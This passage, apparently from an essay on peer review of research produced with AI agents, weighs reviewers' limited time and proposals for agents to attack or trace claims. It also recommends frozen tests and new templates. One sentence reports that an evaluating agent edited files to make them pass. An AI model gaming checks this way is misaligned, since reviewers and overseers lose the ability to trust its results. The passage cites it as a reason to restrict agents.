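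Reviewers' limited time may be the largest obstacle. Goldacre and colleagues needed between one and seven hours to check each trial, and an agent can produce reports far faster. Fa and Culjak suggest that reviewers use their own agents to attack a paper's main claim. Lan and colleagues want agents to trace the evidence behind each claim and people to verify the output. Both ideas would save time, but one evaluating agent edited files to make them pass, which is a reason to restrict what such agents can change.

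A frozen test also shortens the review, because the reviewer can check one claim and one script instead of reading 200 calls. A reviewer with only an hour is probably better off writing ten new templates and running the script than reading the log.
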